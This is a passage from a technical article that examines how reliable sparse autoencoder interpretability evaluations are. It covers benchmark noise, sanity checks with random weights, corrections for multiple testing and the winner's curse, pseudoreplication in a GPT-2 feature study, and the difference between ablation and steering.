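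Karvonen and colleagues designed the benchmark to be deterministic, so repeating a test with the same seed should give the same score. Repeating it this way doesn't measure how much the score depends on the seed.

### How much a score varies between runs

David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). He ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features, changing only the test's random seed, which determines, for example, which 1,000 features get a description. The table includes sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five.

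| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, *k* = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, average | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, *N* = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, *N* = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

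The last column gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise. Suppose two SAEs have the same true score and each measurement varies around it with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between the measurements then has variance $2\sigma^2$, so its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. If $\sigma$ were known exactly, 95% of differences would be smaller than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.8\sigma$.

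Chanin had only an estimate, $s$, from five runs. The t-distribution allows for that extra uncertainty by replacing 1.96 with a larger number, which is 2.78 for five runs. The smallest reliable difference is therefore

$$|\Delta|^* = t \times s \times \sqrt{2} = 2.78 \times 1.41 \times s \approx 3.9\,s$$

For automated interpretability, $s$ is 0.004 and the threshold is 0.016. For TPP with *N* = 50, $s$ is 0.021 and the threshold is 0.083, which is almost as large as the score, so one SAE would need nearly twice another's TPP score before one run of each could show a difference.

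Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. It is about $2.3s$ with three runs of each SAE and $1.5s$ with five, by Chanin's formula. (The paper gives 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from the formula.) Five runs would lower the TPP threshold to 0.03. One run takes 20 to 40 minutes on an H100, so a small study can average several.

The thresholds also depend on the SAE and the test settings. For a GPT-2 small SAE, SCR with *N* = 500 had a standard deviation of 0.060, so the threshold of 0.24 was higher than the score of 0.22. For automated interpretability, scoring 200 features instead of 1,000 should make the noise $\sqrt{5}$ times as large and raise the threshold from 0.016 to about 0.036. In Chanin's runs with 200 features, the standard deviation was between 0.005 and 0.012, which is consistent with this estimate.

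RAVEL's average is so stable because when one of its two parts rises, the other falls by almost as much. The cause and isolation scores have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but the standard deviation of their average is only 0.001. A study that reports just one of the two scores therefore needs a much larger difference to rule out noise.

### A different training seed can change the winner

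These thresholds account only for the variation from repeating the test on the same SAEs. A difference above the threshold means the two SAEs probably do differ on that score. It doesn't show that the methods that produced them differ, because a new training seed could change both scores.

Chanin trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP at *N* = 10 and sparse probing at *k* = 1, a different version scored best with each seed. If the best version were picked at random for each seed, all three picks would differ 37.5% of the time, or for about 13 of the 34 scores, so the count itself isn't surprising.

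Splitting the variation in each score by source gives better evidence. For sparse probing at *k* = 1, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variation, the version of the SAE for only 5%, and differences between checkpoints within a run for the rest. The version accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of the 34 scores: four basic measures (including explained variance), two sae-probes scores and RAVEL's average.

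This was a hard test, because the four versions may hardly differ in quality. The scores ranked SAEs more consistently when Chanin compared four that he had deliberately made different, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 instead of 0.08. But many papers propose small changes to an existing method. If such a paper compares sparse probing scores from only one SAE per method, the differences may mostly come from the training seed.

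### Some scores get worse with training

Chanin also followed four SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training. Reconstruction, sparse probing, automated interpretability and the average RAVEL score all improved, but TPP and SCR fell for all four SAEs when *N* was 50 or more. Even at the standard setting of *N* = 10, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

Chanin takes the decline as a clear sign that these scores are faulty. Another explanation, which the decline alone can't rule out, is that training makes some concepts harder to isolate. For instance, absorption gets worse with longer training, so an analyst who removes a fixed number of features would miss more of the concept.

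Chanin's test on synthetic data is more convincing, because the true features were known. He trained 35 SAEs of five types on the data and built a perfect SAE from the true features. SCR at *N* = 10 ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Among the trained SAEs, SCR's rank correlation with recovery of the true features was 0.65 at *N* = 10 but −0.64 at *N* = 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse at the larger setting. TPP at *N* = 10 had almost no correlation with recovery. This evidence supports Chanin's recommendation against using either score.

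Sparse probing did much better, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 at *k* = 16, depending on the type of concept. But good scores were too easy to get. Almost every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features it had room to learn, even though the SAEs' average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin couldn't test automated interpretability or RAVEL this way because both need real language. Automated interpretability, the most common evidence for a feature's label, has therefore never passed this kind of test.

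### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, also began with synthetic data. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 true features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct width and L0.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real language, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but found only three of the 3,200 true features.

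Tang and colleagues had already shown that such failures are possible. However, these percentages may not carry over to language models. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, the random-dictionary baseline is about 0.34, compared with 0.14 for a typical SAE on GPT-2 small, so true features interfere with each other more in the synthetic data. TopK's advantage may also be specific to synthetic data, since Korznikov and colleagues found that it did not stand out from the other types on real activations.

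### SAEs with partly random weights

On real activations, nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary SAEs with three versions in which training couldn't freely choose the features:

- A random decoder, whose directions never change from their random starting values. In the results below, these values match the overall spread of the real activations.
- A nearly random decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
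- A random encoder, which fixes the direction that each feature detects. Training can still adjust the thresholds and the decoder.

If the standard scores depended on learned features, these versions should do much worse. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160. Each figure is an average over three seeds, and the two noisier scores also have standard deviations.

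| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.72 ± 0.05 |
| Nearly random decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 ± 0.04 | 0.73 ± 0.04 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 ± 0.01 | 0.55 ± 0.03 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 ± 0.01 | 0.64 ± 0.03 |

According to the paper's abstract, the restricted versions match trained SAEs on sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72) and automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90). These figures use the best restricted version for each score. No single version matches the trained SAE on every score. The nearly random decoder does well on RAVEL but worse on sparse probing, and the random decoder does the opposite.

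The automated interpretability result is also less certain than the others, because it comes from a single run with 200 features per SAE. If the noise is similar to Chanin's, the smallest reliable difference at that sample size is about 0.036. The observed gap of 0.03 falls below this, though it would pass the threshold for 1,000 features. The result is compatible with no difference and with one about twice as large as the observed gap. The graphs that compare SAEs at different levels of sparsity also use only one seed.

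### What does a small gap show?

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether trained SAEs beat the restricted versions across two models, three layers and two types of SAE. The difference was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three seeds, a non-significant result doesn't show that two versions are equally good. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap between the sparse probing scores of 0.72 and 0.69 runs from −0.03 to 0.08.

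A gap that is small but larger than the noise shows that training the part restricted in the control improves the score, and how much of the score is available without that training. Guessing scores 0.50 on sparse probing, so the trained SAE's score of 0.72 is 0.22 above chance. The random decoder is 0.19 above chance, or 87% as much. A researcher can therefore claim that the SAE beats the control, but can't cite the whole 0.72 as evidence that its decoder directions are meaningful.

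However, some of these comparisons test only the encoder, because sparse probing and automated interpretability use the feature activations and not the decoder directions. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each feature had the wrong one. The automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790 and sparse probing barely changed, while RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290 and both SCR and TPP fell to about zero. An SAE with a random decoder can still learn when each feature should be active, so it isn't surprising that its features get good labels.

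The random encoder is the better control for these two scores, and it did worse. Its sparse probing accuracy was 0.64, about the same as the 0.65 Karvonen and colleagues got without an SAE, by training the classifier directly on individual entries of the activation vector. About 30% of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7, while the trained SAE's average score was 0.90. Learning when features should be active therefore seems to improve their labels.

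The nearly random decoder can also still learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Some ordinary SAEs move even less than this control allows, with an average similarity of 0.895 in the *Feature Lottery?* paper. Korznikov and colleagues see this as a sign that SAEs mostly make efficient use of random directions. It could also mean that a modest learned component is enough to represent a concept. The RAVEL result can't distinguish between these explanations, but freezing the decoder completely reduced the score from 0.72 to 0.55.

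### Plausible labels from models that learned nothing

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers, and trained TopK SAEs on the activations. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE. To test each description, they gave a language model texts with certain words marked and asked whether the marks fitted the description.

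Features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones. Both scored far better than a control in which every word received a new random vector each time it appeared. The pattern held across model sizes, though only the smallest model had repeated runs, with five seeds.

The control helps explain the result. In a random model, the same word always starts with the same vector, and some of that consistency remains after the random layers. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the word "papers", and a language model can accurately describe the text that activates it, even though the random model has learned nothing about papers. The accuracy of the description is therefore not evidence that the model being studied has learned something.

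The average score didn't reflect some differences between the features of the trained and random models. In the random models, most features were active on one word or a few. In the trained models, later layers had more features that were active on many different words, and some of these had good descriptions. One was active on words such as "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. Heap and colleagues limit their conclusion to the scores, as in the title of the conference version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

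Reproducibility may distinguish trained models from random ones better than standard quality scores do. The share of stable features collapsed in Gerasimov and colleagues' random version of GPT-2, so many of the features that get good labels in a random model might not reappear when the SAE is retrained with a different seed. Nobody seems to have measured both label quality and stability on the same SAEs.

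According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted Heap and colleagues' results in their replies, but thought that the labelling method partly explained them. This objection is little help to anyone who labels features with the same kind of method. Detailed public replies to Chanin or to Korznikov and colleagues are harder to find.

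### What a good score means for one feature

An SAE's average score is a poor guide to the score of any one feature. In Chanin's audit, the average over 1,000 features had a standard deviation of 0.004. If most of that variation comes from which features were sampled, the scores of individual features have a standard deviation of around $0.004 \times \sqrt{1000}$, or 0.13. An SAE with an average of 0.84 would then have many features that score below 0.7, so a claim about one feature requires a score for that feature.

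That score is uncertain because Korznikov and colleagues tested each description on 100 texts. If the language model classifies 88 of them correctly, the standard error is about 0.03 and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.82 to 0.94. With this sample size, a difference of a few points between two features can't be distinguished from chance.

A label that is far too broad can also score high. Suppose a feature is active only on apologies, which appear in 0.5% of texts, but its label is "polite language", which fits every apology and 5% of all other texts. If a perfect judge tested the label on 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 random texts that don't, it would classify all 50 activating texts and about 47 or 48 of the others correctly, for a score of about 0.97. But among ordinary texts that fit the label, only one in 11 would activate the feature. Testing the label on polite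 texts without an apology would reveal this problem more reliably than testing it on random texts.

A good score on a varied test is evidence that the label predicts where the feature is active in similar text. It isn't evidence of what the feature does to the model's output, because the test ignores the decoder direction. It also can't show that the feature would return in another run, as Paulo and Belrose's legal citation feature illustrates.

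A researcher needs a control to claim that a feature reflects something the model learned. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their restricted versions on the same data, with several seeds if possible. At their scale, this takes about 12 hours per SAE on an A100. Chanin used a control that needs no training, an SAE with random weights and a threshold that gives it the same L0 as the trained SAE. Its features had an average interpretability score of 0.69, compared with 0.79 for the trained SAE.

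An analyst with a laptop and a published SAE could build the same control, label a few hundred of the control's features, and count how many score as high as the feature of interest. If the analyst picked that feature because it had the best score among thousands, the fair comparison is with the best score among the same number of control features.

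## How should one feature be selected from thousands?

Most studies of a single feature begin by searching for the one that differs most between two groups of prompts. Among thousands of features, some will differ by chance, and the largest measured difference will usually overstate the true one. Standard statistical methods can deal with both problems, but they don't help if the prompts are too alike to support the conclusion.

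### False positives among 24,576 tests

Suppose none of the 24,576 features in Bloom's layer-8 SAE for GPT-2 small is related to the model's errors. If an analyst tests each one and accepts any p-value below 0.05, about 5% of them, or 1,229 features, will pass by chance. The real number is usually lower, because a feature that doesn't activate on any prompt can't differ between the groups being compared. Even 100 false positives would be more than most small studies could follow up.

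Running many tests without correcting for their number can produce false positives. Neuroscientists demonstrated this in 2009 by showing photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis, which lacked this correction, found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar experiment on a BERT model with random weights, which had learned nothing. The experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05.

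A correction for multiple testing should remove those correlations. It wouldn't remove effects that are real but uninteresting, such as the word features that SAEs find in random models. For these, the paper recommends repeating the analysis on a randomised network and checking whether the trained network shows a larger effect.

Statisticians outside the field, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), also warn in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples, which makes cherry-picking a concern. They call for multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons.

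### Which errors should a correction limit?

The strictest common approach limits the *family-wise error rate*, the chance of at least one false positive among all the tests. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is slightly more lenient. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/24,576, the next with 0.05/24,575 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

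The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the selected features. It also sorts the p-values, then finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest p-value, $m$ is the number of tests and $q$ is the false discovery rate the analyst will accept. It selects the $k$ features with the smallest p-values.

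The table compares the methods for 24,576 tests at a level of 0.05. It uses the 146th feature as an example because 146 features passed Holm's test in the GPT-2 study described below.

| Method | What it limits | p-value the 146th feature needs | Assumption about the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Errors in each test separately | 0.05 | None |
| Bonferroni | Chance of any false positive | $2.03 \times 10^{-6}$ | None |
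| Holm | Chance of any false positive | $2.05 \times 10^{-6}$ | None |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | Expected share of false positives | $3.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | Independent, or positively dependent in a specific way |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | Expected share of false positives | $2.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | None |

With this many tests, Holm's method is hardly different from Bonferroni's, while Benjamini-Hochberg accepts p-values about 146 times as large. But an analyst who selects 146 features should expect up to about seven of them, on average, to be false positives. SAE features often respond to the same words, so false positives tend to occur together, and an analyst might get none in most studies and dozens in an unlucky one.

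A compromise is to limit the chance of getting $k$ or more false positives, with $k$ chosen in advance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) does this to help economists find differences between two sets of texts. It uses around 10,000 SAE features and as few as several hundred texts. The method estimates from the data how the features vary together, whereas Bonferroni has to allow for the worst possible dependence. Each of Carlson's examples took about an hour on one A100.

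The choice between Holm's method and Benjamini-Hochberg depends on how the selected features will be used. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used Holm's method because they planned to read the description of every significant feature, and a false positive with a plausible description is hard to dismiss. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* uses Benjamini-Hochberg to pick candidates that it then tests on other prompts, so a few false positives do less harm. Neither method is hard to apply, since *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes both.

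### Knockoffs and the Gaussian assumption

Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg usually start from a separate test of each feature. *Model-X knockoffs* address a different question: does a feature help to predict the outcome when the analyst already knows all the others? For each feature, the method generates an artificial copy that has the same relationships with the other features but no connection of its own to the outcome. The analyst then fits one model to the real features and the copies together and computes

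$$W_j = \lvert \beta_j \rvert - \lvert \tilde\beta_j \rvert$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight the model gives to feature $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ is the weight it gives to the copy. A feature with no information of its own is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features that lose by at least $t$ is therefore an estimate of how many uninformative features win by at least $t$. The method finds the smallest $t$ for which

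$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

and selects every feature with $W_j \ge t$.

Enkhbayar's *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applied this method to an SAE with 32,768 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The study kept the 512 features with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences from film reviews and tested which of them helped predict whether a sentence was positive. The method selected 129 features at a false discovery rate of 0.1. The formula implies that at most 11 features lost to their copies by the same margin.

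Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of these features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The 75% figure doesn't follow, because a feature can also fail the test when there are too few sentences or when another feature carries the same information. The method also doesn't guarantee that at most 10% of these 129 features are false positives, since the false discovery rate is an average over repeated studies.

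The guarantee also requires realistic copies. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian distribution, which matches the features' averages and correlations but not the shape of their distributions. SAE activations are never negative and are usually exactly zero. The feature with the third-highest $W$ was active on only 5.2% of the sentences, but its Gaussian copy would have a different value on every sentence, many of them negative.

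It is hard to predict how much this matters. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, proved that the false discovery rate can rise in proportion to the errors in the assumed distribution of each feature given the others. In a simulation in *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018), the data came from a mixture of three Gaussians. The false discovery rate was 0.18 with copies drawn from a fitted mixture and 0.56 with copies drawn from a single Gaussian. *Rejoinder* (2019), a contribution to a debate about knockoffs in genetics, argues that knockoffs are usually quite robust in practice, because the theory demands more than is necessary to control false discoveries. It also notes that Gaussian copies can lose all their power to detect real features when features are nearly redundant.

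Enkhbayar's results alone can't show whether 10% or 50% of the 129 features are false. A direct check would keep the real activations, generate artificial labels from a known set of features, and count how many other features the method selects. Repeating the analysis with new copies would also help, because the study used one random seed and another could produce a different list. The study reports the classifier's 77.4% accuracy only for the sentences used to fit it.

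Knockoffs are poorly suited to the smallest studies. Enkhbayar's version needs more texts than features, so an analyst with 300 prompts would first have to discard about 99% of Bloom's features.

### Why the top feature looks stronger than it is

A correction for multiple testing determines which features count as significant but doesn't change their estimated effects. The largest of those estimates are usually too large, because every estimate contains some error and a feature is more likely to rank first if the error inflates its estimate.

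For small effects, the standard error of Cohen's $d$ is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two groups. With 61 failed prompts and 239 successful ones, it is 0.14. Suppose ten features all have a true $d$ of 0.5 and their errors are independent. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.72 on average, but the same feature will average only 0.5 on new prompts. With 24,576 active features and no real effects at all, the largest $d$ would be about 0.6 in one direction or the other, and convention calls anything above 0.5 at least a medium effect.

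Geneticists, who often test a million or more genetic variants at once, call this the *winner's curse*. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* separates two sources of the bias: ranking many variants and looking at the top ones, and reporting only those that pass a strict threshold. Most SAE studies do both. *The projack* describes a psoriasis study that tested 480,000 variants in 2,750 people. When the researchers measured ten of the most significant variants again in 10,000 people, all ten had weaker effects than before.

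The effect of the strongest variant shrank relatively little, though. A candidate far ahead of the others needs little luck to come first, so the bias is worst when several are nearly tied.

### Selecting on some prompts and testing on others

The simplest remedy is to divide the prompts into two sets, select the feature on one and measure its effect on the other. Luck in the first set doesn't affect the second, so the new estimate isn't inflated. The analyst also tests only one feature on the second set, so there is no need to correct for testing thousands.

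Splitting the data makes the estimate less precise. If an analyst split the 300 prompts above in half, each half would have about 30 failures and the standard error of $d$ would rise from 0.14 to 0.20. With fewer prompts for selection, the analyst is also more likely to pick the wrong feature. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which reviews remedies for the winner's curse in randomised experiments, describes recovering some of the lost precision by swapping the two sets, repeating the procedure and averaging the results. In an SAE study, the two halves may select different features, and the average then describes how well the selection procedure works, not the effect of one feature. For most small studies, generating more prompts is easier. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* used 7,063 prompts for selection and kept 1,755 for evaluation.

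A split works only if the two sets are separate. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two Gemma 3 models. They turned about 22,500 questions into almost 1.5 million prompts by varying the template, answer order and response type. They split the questions rather than the prompts, using about 60% for discovery and 20% each for validation and testing. A random split of the prompts would have put nearly every test question in the discovery set too, in a different format.

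Nourbakhsh and colleagues also screened out features that might predict errors for irrelevant reasons. They measured how much each feature depended on the letter of the correct answer, the template, the order of the answers and the content of the text, and excluded any feature that ranked in the top 20% on any of the four. This screen excluded 95.5% of the features that an adapted version of an existing method selected. Part of that high figure reflects how strict the screen is, since 59% of all features would fail it if the four rankings were unrelated ($1 - 0.8^4$).

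Held-out data can also be used to test whether removing a feature affects the model's predictions as its associations suggest. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trains SAEs on two Pythia models with 60% of its data, uses another 20% to find the next token most strongly associated with each feature, and tests the 150 strongest associations at each layer on the rest. Removing the feature specifically harmed predictions of its token in 45% of the cases that could be evaluated, compared with 0.5% for control features that were about equally active. Selection by association was therefore far better than chance, but in more than half of the cases that could be evaluated, the association didn't correctly predict the effect of removing the feature.

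### A feature labelled "cryptographic keys"

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's laptop study of GPT-2 small shows how these problems combine. They used a standard test called indirect object identification, in which the model should complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Anna gave the keys to" with "Tom". Their program generated 300 prompts from 29 names, eight places, eight objects and four sentence templates. GPT-2 small answered 239 correctly (79.7%) and failed on 61.

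For each prompt, they averaged the activations of Bloom's 24,576 layer-8 features over the last three tokens, then compared the failed and successful prompts on every feature. After Holm's correction, 146 features differed significantly, and 105 had an absolute $d$ above 0.8. Feature 17,491 came first with a $d$ of 2.93. Its average activation was 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on successful ones. Its automatically generated label, which scored 96 out of 100, described references to cryptographic keys.

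This suggests that the word "keys" may make GPT-2 represent encryption, which would interfere with working out who received the keys. Moghadasi and Ghaderi considered this explanation and then tested it.

A $d$ of 2.93 is too large to be due to chance, which would give a largest $d$ of only about 0.6 even if all 24,576 features were active. But the feature was almost inactive unless the object in the sentence was "the keys". It was active on 45 prompts (42 failed and three successful), exactly the number about keys. GPT-2 failed on 42 of those 45 (93.3%), compared with 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). The feature therefore identified a word, and GPT-2 usually failed on prompts containing it.

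The feature's activation also barely differed between failed and successful prompts about keys. The published averages work out to about 14.9 per prompt across the 42 failed prompts where the feature was active, and about 14.5 across the three successful prompts. Three prompts are too few for a firm comparison, but these figures give no evidence that the model fails when the feature is more active.

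### Three hundred prompts, eight objects

Moghadasi and Ghaderi report a p-value of $8.79 \times 10^{-33}$ for the difference in failure rates between the keys and the other objects. This calculation treats the 300 prompts as independent observations. That is reasonable for the narrow claim that GPT-2 does worse on sentences about keys, and the evidence for it is strong, because the prompts combine many different names, places and templates. But the evidence that a feature's activity is related to failure in general comes from eight objects, only one of which activates the feature.

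The evidence is much weaker when the objects are the unit of analysis. A feature that is active on one of eight objects has a one in eight chance of matching the object with the most failures even if the two are unrelated, which gives a p-value of 0.125. This still overstates the evidence, because the analysis searched thousands of features, many of which respond to particular words. If GPT-2 had failed on "the flowers" instead, a feature for flowers would probably have ranked first.

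Treating related observations as independent is called *pseudoreplication*. It is common in other fields. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. The same problem arises in language model benchmarks that include several questions about one passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors that account for these clusters of questions. For a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the standard error was three times as large as the usual calculation gave.

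A simple formula shows how much information clustered prompts contain. With $n$ prompts per cluster and a correlation of $\rho$ between prompts in the same cluster, the variance of an average is larger by a factor called the *design effect*:

$$1 + \rho\,(n - 1)$$

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites this formula in arguing against pooling repeated measurements. The published counts imply a $\rho$ of roughly 0.6 for failures in the GPT-2 study. With an average of 37.5 prompts per object, the design effect is about 23, so the 300 prompts provide about as much information as 13 independent ones for predicting how often GPT-2 would fail with new objects. The estimate of $\rho$ is rough because it depends mostly on one unusual object.

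Adding more prompts with the same eight objects would hardly help. With 100 objects and three prompts for each, the same $\rho$ would give a design effect of 2.2 and an effective sample of 136 from the same number of prompts. Correcting for clustering in the analysis is a poor substitute for using more objects, because clustered standard errors are unreliable with few clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum and reports that tests with 11 to 20 produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time instead of 5%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) also found that clustered standard errors gave inaccurate intervals in small samples.

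To detect this problem, the analyst would have to select features using prompts about some objects and test them on prompts about others, where feature 17,491 doesn't activate. Holm's correction couldn't have revealed it, because the correction takes the 24,576 p-values as given. A random held-out split couldn't have either, because prompts about keys would appear in both halves and the feature would do about as well in the second as in the first.

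### Three checks on the keys feature

Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran three checks on their explanation, and their published numbers support some further conclusions.

They first removed the feature's contribution at every token of the 45 prompts about keys. If the feature were causing the failures, accuracy should have risen towards the 92.5% that GPT-2 achieved on the other prompts. Instead it fell from three correct answers out of 45 (6.7%) to two (4.4%).

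The usual confidence interval of two standard errors either side is unreliable for counts this small, and for three out of 45 it would extend below zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for such cases, which stays between 0% and 100% and is more accurate in small samples. The Wilson interval runs from about 2% to 18% before the ablation and from 1% to 15% after it, so the difference of one prompt is no evidence that the ablation made the model worse. The result does rule out a large recovery, because only two answers were correct after the ablation. At most two of the 42 failures can therefore have become successes, and the Wilson interval for two out of 42 reaches about 16%. The feature could still be responsible for a small share of the failures, or it could be one of several features that cause the failures together. Moghadasi and Ghaderi mention the second possibility,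 and also that the damage may occur before layer 8.

Next, they tested whether the SAE was needed to predict failure. They trained simple classifiers on different inputs and scored each by how often it ranked a failed prompt above a successful one, so a score of 0.5 is chance.

| Input to the classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| Feature 17,491 alone | 0.839 |
| Top 10 features | 0.837 |
| Top 100 features | 0.927 |
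| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| Raw activations (768 numbers) | 0.929 |

The raw activations did as well as the SAE features, so the SAE made the signal easier to name but no easier to detect. Moghadasi and Ghaderi apparently ranked the features using all 300 prompts, including those they later used to score the classifiers. This would favour the top 10 and top 100 features, so correcting it could only strengthen their conclusion.

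Feature 17,491 scores 0.839, practically the same as a classifier that checks only whether the object is "the keys". That classifier would flag 42 of the 61 failures and three of the 239 successes, which gives a score of 0.838. The feature's activation therefore adds nothing to knowing the word. The nine features ranked just below it add nothing either, presumably because they respond to the same word.

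Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the study with five prompt seeds, including the original. GPT-2 failed on 75.0% to 93.3% of prompts about keys, so the behaviour is robust. The original run had the highest rate, and the other four averaged about 83%. Feature 17,491 ranked first only in the original run. Because they picked the feature from that run, the fair count is zero out of four new seeds.

The change in top feature between seeds is closer to a tie than to a failed replication. In the original run, the five highest values of $d$ were 2.93, 2.90, 2.89, 2.79 and 2.78. Even if all 300 prompts were independent, the standard error of a $d$ this large would be about 0.19, much larger than the gaps between these values. The features that ranked first with the other seeds had originally ranked second (twice), third and fifth. All of them probably detect "keys", and a slightly different set of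 prompts is enough to change their order. The study records only the top feature for each seed, so it doesn't show whether feature 17,491 kept a $d$ near 2.9 throughout. Reporting its $d$ for every seed would have been more informative than reporting its rank.

The seeds changed the combinations of names, places, objects and templates, but all five runs used the same eight objects, so they share the problem of clustering. They also used the same SAE, so the check doesn't test whether an SAE trained with another seed would have a feature for keys.

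Moghadasi and Ghaderi also repeated the analysis without the prompts about keys. Only five features passed Holm's correction, down from 146, and the largest $d$ fell from 2.93 to about 1.40. That value is probably too high, because it is the largest of thousands of estimates and, with 19 failures left, the standard error of a small $d$ is 0.24. Failure rates for the other seven objects still ranged from 0% to 16.2%, so some of the five features may again be detecting particular objects. Checking this would require new prompts, preferably with new objects, because 19 failures are too few to split.

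## Does changing a feature confirm what it does?

Removing GPT-2's keys feature didn't repair the failures it was associated with. Interventions like this give much stronger evidence than associations do. But the two common kinds, ablation and steering, measure different things, and a small study can easily use too few prompts or leave out a control.

### Ablation and steering measure different effects

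Let $F(x)$ be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, as a function of the activations $x$ at the SAE's layer. An intervention adds an edit $\Delta$ to the activations. Its effect is $F(x + \Delta) - F(x)$, averaged over prompts.

Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero, which changes the model's activations at each token by $-f_i(x)\,d_i$. This edit is large where the feature is strongly active and zero where it is inactive, so the average effect estimates how much the output depends on the feature in ordinary use. Mean ablation instead sets the feature to its average activation, which also changes tokens where the feature was inactive.

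Steering adds the same multiple of the direction $d_i$ to the activations on every prompt, including prompts where the feature is normally inactive. It estimates how the output would change if the activations moved in that direction, even if they never do so on natural text.

Ablating a feature and adding it where it is inactive often give different results. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested 405 features both ways. Ablation confirmed a specific effect on the associated next token for 183 of them. Adding the feature confirmed the effect for 162 of those 183 and for another 100 that ablation had not confirmed.

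Both kinds of edit should leave unchanged the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Otherwise the test also measures the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) points out that fixing a feature at a chosen value can weaken it on some prompts and strengthen it on others, so the effect may change sign.

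### Why activations alone can't give the answer

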